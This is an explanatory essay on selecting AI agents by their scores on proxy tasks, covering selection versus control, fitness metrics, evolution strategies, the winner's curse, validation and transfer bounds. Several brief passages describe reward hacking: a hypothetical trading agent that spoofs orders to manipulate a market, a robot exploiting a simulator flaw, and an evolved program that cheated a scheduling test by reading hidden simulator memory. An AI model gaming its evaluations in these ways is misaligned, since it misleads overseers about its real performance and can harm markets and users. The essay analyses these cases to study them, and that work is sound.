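# Choosing an AI agent by its results on other tasks

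## The proposal and the argument behind it

Developers usually build an AI agent by having many versions attempt a task, scoring each attempt and keeping the version that scores best. This works well for chess, where a lost game uses little computing time and the next game starts from the same position. The method is poorly suited to an agent that has to trade with real money, or run a cooling plant while learning how that particular plant behaves, because a poor attempt loses money or wears out equipment, and developers can't return the market to its earlier state to try another version.

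One way around the difficulty is to choose the agent by its results on other tasks. A firm that wants a trading agent could test thousands of versions on past prices, games or simulated machines, and let only the best performer trade. Whether the firm should trust that agent depends on how well results on one task predict results on another.

### Terms

The *target task* is the task the agent will eventually do. A *proxy task* is a related task that developers use in its place while choosing an agent. It is either a replay of recorded data, such as last year's prices, or a *simulator*, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action. The *candidates* are the agents being compared.

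Most candidates are *policies*, rules that map what an agent observes to what it does. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) uses the standard notation, in which a policy π gives an action *a* for the agent's current state *s*, and the task returns a *reward* *r*(*s*, *a*), a number for how good that action was in that state. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that use these rewards to train a policy. An *episode* is a stretch of experience, such as one game of chess, that developers score separately before resetting the task. A candidate can also be a *learning rule*, a procedure that changes a policy based on experience, which an agent needs if it is to learn while it works. The *fitness metric* is the single number, calculated from scores on the proxy tasks, that determines whether a candidate stays in the search.

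*Gradient training* is a search method that works on one candidate at a time, usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. It estimates which way to change each number to raise the score, changes them all slightly, and repeats. *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies, scores them, drops the worst, and copies the survivors again. It uses only the scores from the task. Both methods need an enormous number of scored attempts, so both are hard to use on a target task where each attempt takes a lot of time or money.

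The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two situations in which an agent cannot train on the real task. In robotics, the agent may have only an inaccurate simulation to practise on. In stock and energy markets, or in medical trials, developers may have only past observations and no way to collect more.

### Selection and control

The theoretical background comes from Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides examples of "optimisation" into two clusters, without formally defining either cluster.

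The example of a *selection process* is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs an option, such as one setting of a neural network's parameters, gets feedback on its quality, and tries another. After many rounds, it outputs a single choice. The algorithm can try any option at any time, and trying one does not change how good the next one is. Bad options do no harm because only the final output counts.

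A heat-seeking missile is the example of a *control process*. Its sensors locate the target, and its guidance system must turn their readings into fin movements. The missile flies only one path. Each correction changes which later corrections are possible, and nobody knows whether the flight went well until it is over. An observer can say the missile did better than it might have only by reasoning about flights that never took place.

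Demski finds no single feature that separates the two in every case, though the amount of resources each evaluation uses comes close. As evaluations use more and more resources, a search becomes pure control in the limit, because the searcher must commit to one option without testing it. The multi-armed bandit shows why the resources used matter even in a very simple setting. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds that never change, so nothing the gambler does makes a later option worse. Demski still counts this as control, because every pull wins or loses real money as well as giving information.

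The two kinds often occur together. Demski notes that engineers very often design good controllers by search, such as when they train a neural network in a physics simulator to steer a robot. Evolution produced animals in a similar way. A selection process can therefore produce a controller, and the 2019 proposal relies on this.

### The 2019 exchange

The proposal appeared in the comments under Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019). A myopic agent gives up no present reward for the sake of later reward, and the post ends with the conjecture that, roughly, no learning setup will produce an agent wholly free of myopia. A commenter, whom Demski identifies in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) as Ofer, doubted this and made an argument involving evolutionary algorithms, but later withdrew it.

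Demski answered that any global search will find the best option under a fixed evaluation function if it runs for long enough, but that this was beside the point. Assuming that the environment can be simulated, Demski said, "fundamentally changes the problem from a control problem to a selection problem". Demski then asked how Ofer would apply evolutionary algorithms to online learning, in which an agent learns while its actions have real consequences, and to settings where experience does not divide into episodes.

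Ofer replied that a selection process could produce a system that does well at an online learning task by using a fitness metric based on performance in many other online learning tasks. Data already exist for some of these, such as predicting stock prices from past records, and developers can simulate others, such as Atari games or a robotic arm with boxes. For an environment that nobody can simulate, Ofer likewise proposed running the selection on tasks that people can simulate. Ofer also expected companies to spend heavily on selection processes, and thought it plausible that in a lucrative field such as algorithmic trading, some would try evolutionary methods in the hope of beating a network trained with gradients.

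The reply did not satisfy Demski, who saw little difference between this scheme and gradient training used in the same way. An environment that nobody can simulate has no "reset button", so the agent cannot go back and try again. Tasks that can be simulated therefore tend to be the ones that can be divided into episodes. Ofer had wondered whether the problem was merely that feedback is rare. Demski thought it was not, because feedback is also rare in chess, which still divides perfectly into games. Control is hard because the agent has to learn even though something from arbitrarily far back can affect what happens now. Demski also objected, more narrowly, that replaying past prices assumes the agent's trades do not affect the price, and that separate tasks give an agent no reason to plan across them.

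*The Credit Assignment Problem*, which Demski published a few weeks later, explains what is lost without a reset. An agent may take the decisive action at time 12 and see the payoff at time 32, after much else has happened. Offline, a developer doesn't need to work out which action earned which reward, because they can run each fixed design from start to finish and compare the total rewards. This comparison is impossible online, where there is only one run. Researchers call a method "model-free" when the learner never predicts the effects of its actions. Demski criticizes these methods, pointing out that many of them run each policy repeatedly in a simulator, which is itself a very good model of the world.

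The same essay compares the disagreement with Ofer to an older one in AI. In the 1970s John Holland, who had recently invented genetic algorithms, began work on systems of many small rules that would pay one another for useful services while the system ran. Assigning the payments correctly turned out to be very difficult, because some rules could accumulate payments by triggering useful rules without contributing anything themselves. A rival school, known as the Pittsburgh style, instead scored whole sets of rules by overall performance and evolved the sets. Ofer's proposal belongs with the Pittsburgh style. It avoids the problem of assigning credit to individual contributions by judging whole agents on complete runs, but this works only where complete runs are plentiful.

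Demski's objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out the proposal. Ofer suggests running the evolutionary search on tasks that can be reset and using only the finished controller on the live market, much as a network is trained in a physics simulator and then used in a robot. The objection does show how little the search has measured, since it has compared thousands of candidates on the proxy tasks and none on the target. *Selection vs Control* makes the general point, in terms of map and territory, that a search inside a model can do only as well as the model allows, while an agent's success ultimately depends on the true consequences of its actions.

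### Four premises

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let *F*(*c*) be the fitness of a candidate *c* on the proxy tasks, and *V*(*c*) the reward that *c* would collect on the target. The search returns the candidate with the highest *F*. The developers hoped for one with a high *V*. To get from the one to the other, and from there to an agent they would be glad to have, they need four premises:

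1. Developers cannot use the target task itself for selection.
2. They can score candidates on the proxy tasks cheaply and accurately.
3. A candidate that wins on the proxy tasks also does well on the target task.
4. The winner pursues on the target task what its designers want.

The first premise is the reason for using proxies. It is false wherever developers can make many attempts on the target with few resources and no harm, because they can then measure *V* directly. In that case the method is merely unnecessary.

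Scoring candidates accurately and with little effort requires a usable simulator, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that real systems rarely have a good one. Some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model properly; others vary too much, as when one robot arm has to assemble arbitrary objects. Recorded data are also limited, because logs cover only what happened under the controller that was running at the time. Statistical methods can estimate from them how a different policy would have done, for instance by giving more weight to the stretches where the old controller happened to act as the new policy would. But the estimate gets harder to make as the two policies diverge, and the logs contain the least information about a candidate that behaves in a really new way, which may be the one worth finding.

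The agent that scores best on the proxy tasks may not be the best at the target task, even when every proxy score is exact. The target may differ from the proxies in a way that matters, or the agent may have scored best because of a quirk that exists only in the proxies. For example, a robot might learn to walk in a simulator by exploiting an error in how it models friction. The robot's simulated score would be accurate, but it would fall over on a real floor.

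The fourth premise concerns what the agent is aiming at, and it can be false even when the agent earns high reward on the target. Suppose a trading agent does best in a simulated market that scores agents by their account balance. On a live exchange, it might raise its balance by placing large orders, letting other traders react, and cancelling the orders before anyone can fill them. *V* would be excellent even though the agent was manipulating the market, and the designers might not find out until a regulator told them.

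### A small trial on the target

The first premise is false for some commercially important agents, although it looks like the safest of the four. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent Composer partly on the work it does for real users. In March 2026, Cursor reported that it feeds data from live use back into training and produces a new version of the model about every five hours. It uses real users because it finds a programmer much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, which is fairly easy, and a simulated user introduces errors that real users do not.

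Cursor had already trained a smaller model this way for Tab, a feature that suggests edits as a programmer types. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 times 1.28 is about 1.01), while the number of unwanted ones fell. That is a real improvement, and it came from training on the target task itself. In 2019 Demski had given training a neural network inside a live website as an example of something one would probably not want to do, since performance can drop sharply before it recovers. It is feasible for Tab because a bad suggestion takes only a moment of the user's attention, and because the model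 can make attempts with many users at the same time.

A cooling plant does not have so many users. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that there is often only one instance of a real system, so developers cannot run hundreds of copies at once, and that in fields such as drug therapy the reward may take months to arrive. Some researchers have responded by having an agent learn in a single attempt. *You Only Live Once* (2022) defines "single-life" reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets one long trial, without resets or human help, that ends when it completes the task. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) cites physical robots that learned to walk in one continuous deployment. These results show that an agent can *learn* on a target that never resets, but not that anyone can *select* an agent there, because each deployment tries only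 one learner, which somebody had to pick beforehand. The single-life set-up also gives the agent earlier data from a related environment, so it still relies on a proxy.

Trading falls between the code editor and the cooling plant in how practical it is to test candidates directly. A small live trial is affordable, and the company Nof1 ran one in the autumn of 2025. Protos reported in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* (2025) that six language models each received $10,000 and the same prompts, and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. Four lost money, and OpenAI's ChatGPT lost 63 percent. So Nof1 compared six candidates on something very close to the target task for $60,000.

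But the comparison has little power to rank them. If two trading agents' daily returns each vary independently by 2 percent (one standard deviation), and one agent is truly better by 0.1 percentage points a day, its edge is large, worth about 44 percent over a year of daily trading. Yet after 14 days the random error in the measured difference is about 0.76 points a day, more than seven times the edge. The trial would have to run for about 3,200 days, or nearly nine years, for the edge to be twice the error. Agents that hold similar positions can be told apart sooner, because market swings cancel out in the comparison. But the entrants in Nof1's contest traded differently. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok bet on falling prices more readily than the others, while Claude Sonnet rarely did, so part of the ranking reflects which way prices happened to move in those two weeks. Results from six accounts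 over two weeks can't support the headline's verdict on language models in general.

More money would not shorten the wait, because it would not add independent days in the market. Developers can run a trial on the target task, but not a search that needs thousands of scored candidates, so the first premise holds for trading in the sense the argument needs. The trial is still useful for rejecting agents. When returns vary by 2 percent a day, ordinary bad luck does not produce a 63 percent loss in two weeks, so such a loss shows that the agent is taking far larger risks, and an owner can reject it without a nine-year record.

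## How scores on many tasks become one fitness metric

The fitness metric usually combines a candidate's scores on the proxy tasks in a weighted sum. If *s*ᵢ(*c*) is candidate *c*'s score on task *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that the developers give to that task, the fitness is

*F*(*c*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ(*c*).

The developers still have to decide how to measure each score in the formula and how much each task should count. Either decision can change which candidate wins.

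### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores can't simply be added, because each task has its own units. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores that researchers commonly use for Atari games. In Pong, a player that presses buttons at random averages −20.7 points and a professional human averages 14.6. In Private Eye, the figures are 24.9 and 69,571.3. Going from random to human play in Pong adds 35.3 points to the total, but a candidate can gain as much in Private Eye by closing about 0.05% of the gap between random and human play. Choosing agents by their raw totals would therefore mostly select for skill at Private Eye.

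The standard remedy is to measure each score against two reference players:

*s* = (raw score − random player's score) / (reference player's score − random player's score).

On this scale, a candidate that plays at random gets 0 on every game, and one that matches the reference player gets 1. The scale needs both players. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test bed for general agents, also tried dividing by the random player's score alone. A random player scores almost nothing in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands. Human reference players can also distort the results, since people often play without trying to maximise the score. If the reference player is weak at one game, good scores on that game look enormous.

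The table shows three invented candidates on three games, with normalised scores in brackets. The Breakout references are 1.7 and 30.5.

| Candidate | Pong | Breakout | Private Eye | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 (0.50) | 350 (12.09) | 100 (0.00) | **4.20** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | 18 (1.10) | 40 (1.33) | 3,500 (0.05) | 0.83 | **1.10** | 0.05 |
| C | 2 (0.64) | 20 (0.64) | 40,000 (0.57) | 0.62 | 0.64 | **0.57** |

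Candidate A has the highest mean only because of its Breakout score. B has the highest median, which would stay the same even if B scored nothing in Private Eye. C is below human level on every task but never fails badly, so it has the best worst-case score. Equal weights in the formula give the mean. Fixed weights can't give the median or the worst case, because each puts all the weight on one task, and that task depends on the candidate.

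The same reversal happens with real agents. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared six agents on 57 Atari games. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, had the highest mean (5,662 percent of human level) and the highest median (2,382 percent), yet it played Venture no better than a random player. They then capped the score for each game at 100 percent, so that a very high score in one game could not make up for failure in another. MuZero fell to last place with 89.9 percent, while their own agent, Agent57, scored 100 percent. Capping the scores in the table would make B the winner.

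Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Their reason is mainly statistical. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they needed 50 to 100 training runs per algorithm to estimate the median precisely, and most researchers can run only 3 to 10. But *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that scores differ so much between games that the dropped runs nearly all come from the same few games. Improving an agent on its worst games then doesn't raise its score. This flaw is tolerable in a published summary but more serious in a fitness metric, because a search will keep candidates that neglect those games and do slightly better elsewhere.

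Using a candidate's lowest score on any proxy task as its fitness may appeal to a firm that cares about one target task, if the target might resemble any of the proxies. But if no candidate can do one of the proxy tasks, they all get the same fitness, and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that tasks that look different may test the same skill, so equal weights can count that skill repeatedly. Their solution, Nash averaging, calculates the weights from a game between agents and tasks, so that adding copies of a task doesn't change the result. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that this method can end up judging agents on just a few tasks, and that it gives developers no way to mark some tasks as more important. The second objection matters more here, because a firm that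 wants a trading agent has good reason to count a simulated exchange more heavily than Breakout, and that priority can't be calculated from the scores alone.

### How a search uses the metric

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, use an evolutionary algorithm that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each candidate is a string of 16 bits, and in the easiest version its fitness is twice the number of ones, so the maximum is 32. The population has 50 members. One round goes as follows:

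1. The algorithm copies every member. Each bit of a copy has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a random bit, so about two thirds of the copies come out identical to their parents.
2. It scores the copies.
3. It compares each copy with a randomly chosen member of the population. If the copy scores at least as high, it takes that member's place.

After 2,000 rounds every string had reached 32, while populations that changed at random stayed near 16. Always keeping the higher score works less well when fitness has many separate peaks, because a population can settle on a low peak, where every small change lowers fitness.

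To evolve agents, a developer replaces the bits with a neural network's parameters and the count of ones with *F*. Fifty copies in each of 2,000 rounds make 100,000 candidates, and testing each one on 16 proxy tasks takes 1.6 million runs.

An *evolution strategy* works differently, although the name is similar. It keeps one set of parameters, θ, and uses a population only to find out which way to move it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the step. The algorithm draws *n* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, from a normal distribution, with one number for each parameter. It tries the *n* altered agents θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the alterations, and records the fitness *F*ᵢ of each. Then it updates

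θ ← θ + α · (1/*n*σ) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ εᵢ,

where α is the step size. The sum gives more weight to alterations that scored well, so θ moves towards them.

Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ = 2, and the algorithm tries ε = 1 and ε = −1 with σ = 0.1. The agent at 2.1 scores 54 and the agent at 1.9 scores 50. The estimated gradient is (54 − 50)/(2 × 0.1) = 20, which is the slope between the two points. With α = 0.001, θ moves to 2.02. Salimans and colleagues always test mirrored pairs like this one, which makes the estimate less noisy. They also replace the scores with their ranks so that one extreme score can't dominate the step.

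Ordinary gradient training usually finds its direction by *backpropagation*, which works backwards through the network's calculations to find how each parameter affected the result. Backpropagation can't work through an Atari game or a market, so gradient methods in reinforcement learning vary the agent's actions, record which ones precede high reward, and use backpropagation to make those actions more likely. An evolution strategy varies the parameters instead and needs only the total score of each run. The evolutionary algorithm above doesn't estimate a direction.

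Varying the parameters has an advantage in long tasks. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple gradient estimate based on actions grows almost in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, while the corresponding term for an evolution strategy does not depend on the episode's length. However, their method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a gradient method, to reach the same final performance on most Atari games. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, later used populations of only 30 to adjust billions of parameters in language models. Their method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning method they tried reached 32.5 percent.

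Demski saw little difference between evolving agents on proxy tasks and training them there with gradients. This is largely correct mathematically for evolution strategies, which climb an estimated gradient of the average score of agents near θ. They also need resets as much as gradient training does, and they preserve only what *F* measures. If *F* consists of Countdown puzzles, nothing in the search protects the model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for not thoroughly analysing how their models deteriorated as training continued.

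### Why the winner's score is too high

When many candidates are tested, the one with the highest score is probably good, but luck almost certainly raised its score. Suppose the true skill of 1,000 candidates has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a test on one task adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 36 points above average.

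Most of that lead is luck. Skill accounts for 25 of the 125 units of variance in the scores, so on average one fifth of the winner's lead is real. The winner is truly about 7 points better than average, and its score overstates its skill by 29 points. The most skilled candidate is about 16 points better than average, and the search has probably missed it.

Averaging scores over 16 tasks with independent errors cuts the error from 10 points to 10/√16 = 2.5. The top score drops to about 18 points above average, but the winning agent's true skill rises to about 14.5 points above average.

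This overstatement is called the *winner's curse*. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that it also affects researchers who pick the most successful of several treatments. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its expected size as (1 − *h*²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the top score is expected to be. The 29-point overstatement above is 0.8 × 11.2 × 3.24.

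Averaging over more tasks reduces only the part of the error that is independent from task to task. If all the proxy tasks run on one simulator, for example, a fault in it might favor some candidates on every task. Suppose the error of 10 combines a shared part like this, with standard deviation 6, and an independent part with standard deviation 8 (6² + 8² = 10²). Averaging 16 tasks shrinks the independent part to 2 but leaves the shared part at 6. The winner's true skill is then about 10 points above average, compared with 14.5 if all the error were independent. Even a million tasks would raise it only to about 10.4. An error that raised every candidate's score by the same amount would not affect the choice, because the ranking would stay the same.

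### Validation and held-out tasks

Developers can't remove luck from the scores they select on, but they can check the winner on tasks that weren't used to select it. They usually divide the tasks into three sets. The search generates and scores candidates on the *training* tasks. The developers choose among the finalists on *validation* tasks, then test the chosen agent on *held-out* tasks. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the winner's score on the tasks used for selection and its score on new ones. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents that follows this division strictly. The agents see only their scores on the search data, not the correct answers, and the system makes its final choice on data not used in the search.

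The more candidates developers compare on a validation set, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. If every candidate were equally good and the error in their validation scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among 10 would look about 3 points better than it is, and the top scorer among 1,000 about 6.5 points better. The effect is the same whether developers test the 1,000 candidates at once or one at a time over a year. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes data as part of the search once researchers repeatedly consult them and revise their method in response.

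Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. They kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions, then tested the result on 600 others. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. They found the same bias in GEPA, a widely used program that has a language model improve prompts by studying failures. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's new prompt for a set of school mathematics problems was 6.2 points better than the original by GEPA's own scores, but actually 0.9 points worse. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about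 6 points.

The damage is often smaller than this. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), which searches for good settings for standard learning algorithms, validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps between them. In one set of tests both stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the limited menu of settings, not overfitting, held back further progress. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews evidence that years of reuse have harmed public benchmarks less than theory allows. But in its experiments, AI agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to push the score up aggressively found tricks that worked only on those examples. A search over agents has millions of parameters to adjust and selects for high scores regardless of what produces them, so it looks more like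 that experiment than like a search over a limited menu of settings.

Held-out tasks also fail to reveal a flaw they share with the training tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a study of automatically evolved programs that run language models, found that the answer options of a mathematics benchmark had the same quirk in the search, validation and test sets. A program that exploits such a quirk does just as well on held-out questions. So a small generalisation gap is good evidence about performance on new tasks from the same source, but predicting performance on a different target needs separate arguments, including the bounds on transfer in the next section.

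### Contests without a validation set

Every validation run uses up part of the budget without helping to design the next candidate. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) proposes doing without validation. Its system evolves programs that use language models to solve problems, and chooses between them by head-to-head contests on training examples.

In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 examples, newly drawn at random. The system compares the agents in pairs and updates their Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. If agents *a* and *b* have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*_b, the expected result for *a* is *E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_b − *R*ₐ)/400)). Its new rating is *R*ₐ + 32(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If three new agents, all rated 1500, solve 13, 12 and 12 examples, the first gains about 31 points and the others lose about 16 each. The ratings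 would change by the same amounts if the other two had solved only 2 each, because Elo ignores the margin. This means the developers don't have to normalise scores, but the ratings lose information about how much better one agent did than another.

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 then examines where the agents' results differed, writes a new agent, tests it on examples from an earlier round, and revises it. The new agent competes against the last winner and one of the two highest-rated other agents. After 1,500 evaluations, or about 21 rounds, the system returns the agent with the highest rating.

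Borthwick and colleagues compared this with GEPA and with their adaptation of Autoresearch, in which a single AI session keeps editing one program and uses a validation set to decide which edits to keep. All the methods had the same budget. The last column shows a simpler version of RoboPhD, in which one challenger at a time competes against the current champion.

| Held-out test | RoboPhD | GEPA | Autoresearch | Champion version |
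|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 65.8% | 58.5% | 54.2% | 67.0% |
| Database queries | 64.5% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| Questions on company filings | 50.4% | 40.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | $90.7 | $89.3 | $87.6 | $88.7 |

RoboPhD beat both rivals on three of the four tests, but the results give little evidence about Elo. The champion version did better on two tests and worse on two. Leaving out the trial-and-revision step cut the score on company filings to 41.2 percent, well below Autoresearch. With that step, RoboPhD led Autoresearch by 2.2 points on the test's 922 questions, which is only about one standard error if the two results are independent.

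The case for dropping validation rests on another comparison, in which Borthwick and colleagues halved the validation sets of GEPA and Autoresearch from 200 examples to 100. Test results improved in all eight cases because the savings went to more candidates. They conclude that on a tight budget the best validation set size tends towards zero. Comparing only two sizes is weak evidence for that, and Hu and Tang found no such trend. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16, 64 or 256 validation questions, and MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, gained about twice as much on one task with 256 as with 16.

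Elo ratings are also not very good at finding the best agent. In the RoboPhD simulations, three agents have true success rates of 70, 69 and 68 percent. After 30 rounds of 20 examples, Elo ranked the best one first 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Adding up each agent's 600 results would rank it first about 56 percent of the time. Borthwick and colleagues accept noisy selection because it lets them try more candidates, and they argue that evolution needs only a bias towards the better ones.

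They also say that Elo can handle cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but Balduzzi and colleagues had already shown that it can't. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, which doesn't help predict who wins any match between them. Balduzzi and colleagues also showed that adding copies of a weak agent inflates the rating of whoever beats it. RoboPhD partly guards against this by deducting 200 points from a new agent whose answers are identical to a competitor's.

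During development, the Autoresearch adaptation produced a program that cheated on the cloud-scheduling test. The task is to finish a job by a deadline using cheap machines that may become unavailable at any moment, and the program read their future availability from the simulator's memory. Its cost of $85.4 was lower than that of every legitimate agent. More validation examples would not have exposed the cheating because they ran on the same simulator, so the developers had to redesign the interface to prevent it.

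## When success on proxy tasks should carry over

The third premise is that a candidate that wins on the proxy tasks will also do well on the target. Mathematics supports the weaker claim that if developers draw enough proxy tasks at random from some range, the winner will also do well on average over the rest of that range. Concluding that it will do well on one particular target requires further assumptions about how the target resembles the proxies, and most of the argument depends on those assumptions.

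### A bound for tasks from one distribution

A *task distribution* is a set of possible tasks and how often each one comes up. Suppose developers draw *n* tasks from it independently and give each of *N* candidates a score from 0 to 1 on every task. *F*(*c*) is candidate *c*'s average score on these *n* tasks, and *G*(*c*) is the average score it would get over the whole distribution. The question is how far *G*(*c*) can fall below *F*(*c*).

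For a single candidate that the developers fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

P(*F*(*c*) − *G*(*c*) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²).

A search compares *N* candidates, and any of them might be the lucky one. The chance that at least one of *N* events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability that any candidate's score is too high by ε or more is at most *N*e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε gives

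ε = √((ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*n*).

So with probability at least 1 − *d*, no candidate's average on new tasks is more than ε below its measured average. This holds for every candidate at once, so it holds for the winner even though the winner's score is inflated.

For 1,000 candidates and *d* = 0.05, the two logarithms add up to 9.9. With 57 tasks, the number of games in the usual Atari benchmark, ε is about 0.29, so a winner that scored 0.90 is guaranteed only 0.61. With 1,000 tasks, ε is about 0.07. The number of candidates matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the formula. A million candidates on 1,000 tasks would raise ε to just 0.09. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't apply to Atari, because people chose those games rather than drawing them at random.

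The derivation assumes that the developers list the candidates before they see any scores, but an evolutionary search builds each generation using the previous generation's scores. If the search reuses the same tasks, *N* has to count every candidate it could have produced. A tiny network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings, so ln *N* is about 22,000, and an ε of 0.1 would require 1.1 million tasks. Networks often generalise far better than this count suggests, for reasons the formula does not include. Testing the winner on held-out tasks avoids the problem because *N* is then 1, and 57 such tasks give an ε of 0.16.

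### Baxter's model

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, deals with the counting problem more generally. Baxter's learner picks a *hypothesis space*, a set of possible solutions, and searches inside it whenever it meets a new task. A good space is small enough to search with little data and still contains a good solution to nearly every task. In handwriting recognition, for example, straightening and centring each image first makes every character easier to learn, including characters the program has never seen. Baxter describes an experiment that trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others. Baxter also lists stock-price prediction problems as a family of related tasks. A fixed policy is the special case where each space contains one solution.

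The main theorem states how many tasks the learner needs before its average error on new tasks is, with probability 1 − *d*, at most ε above its measured error:

*n* ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8*C*/*d*).

Here *C*, the *capacity*, is roughly the number of hypothesis spaces that differ noticeably in how well they suit various tasks. Spaces that perform almost alike count once, so *C* can be finite even when the learner can choose from infinitely many spaces, and ln *C* replaces the ln *N* used above. The learner also needs enough examples of each task, though for some families it needs fewer per task as the number of tasks grows, because the tasks share information.

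The constants are very large. For *C* = 1,000, *d* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives about 307,000 tasks, whereas the simple formula for 1,000 fixed candidates gives 495. Baxter's result is best read as a proof that learning across tasks can work, not as advice on how many tasks to collect.

Baxter also points out that a good average "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". Markov's inequality limits the share of tasks with an error of at least γ to the average error divided by γ. If the average error is at most 0.1, at most 20 percent of tasks can have an error of 0.5 or more, so a firm whose target is one more random draw faces up to a 20 percent chance of such a failure. A company that runs thousands of different tasks could accept that risk because its good results would offset the bad ones, but a firm with one cooling plant has no other results to offset a failure.

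### A target from somewhere else

Usually the target is not another random draw. Suppose the proxies come from a distribution *Q* and the target from a different distribution *R*. The *total variation distance* TV(*Q*, *R*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *Q* and *R* give to the same set of tasks. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, moving from *Q* to *R* can lower a candidate's average by at most this distance, so

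average on *R* ≥ *F*(*c*) − √((ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*n*) − TV(*Q*, *R*).

If one in five target tasks is of a kind absent from the proxies, and the rest match the proxies exactly, the last term is 0.2. More proxy tasks shrink the square root but not the last term, which developers can't estimate from proxy tasks alone.

In the extreme case, a firm has one particular target. *R* then puts all its weight on that task, so the distance is 1 minus the probability that *Q* would produce it. No simulator will produce tomorrow's live market, so the distance is 1 and the guarantee is empty. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because total variation counts every difference between tasks, even one that affects no candidate's score. A fairer term would count only the differences that change scores, but to calculate it, developers would have to know how the candidates do on the target, which is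 what they were trying to predict.

An agent can succeed on every proxy task and still fail the real one. Suppose a robot arm has to put heavy boxes on the left and light ones on the right, and in every simulated warehouse the heavy boxes happen to be red and the light ones blue. Candidate A weighs each box, while candidate B looks only at its colour. Both score 1 on every proxy task, so they tie on *F* however many of these warehouses the developers simulate and however they weight the scores. In the real warehouse the heavy boxes are blue and the light ones red, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. The search may well have found B first if colour is easier to learn than weight. The developers could have told the two apart by simulating one warehouse with the colours swapped.

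David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Roughly, they show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of learning or search do equally well on average on cases they have not yet seen. If the target contains ten situations that never arose on the proxies, each with one right action and one wrong one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of right actions. Averaged over all of them, every policy gets five out of ten, including the one that came last on the proxies.

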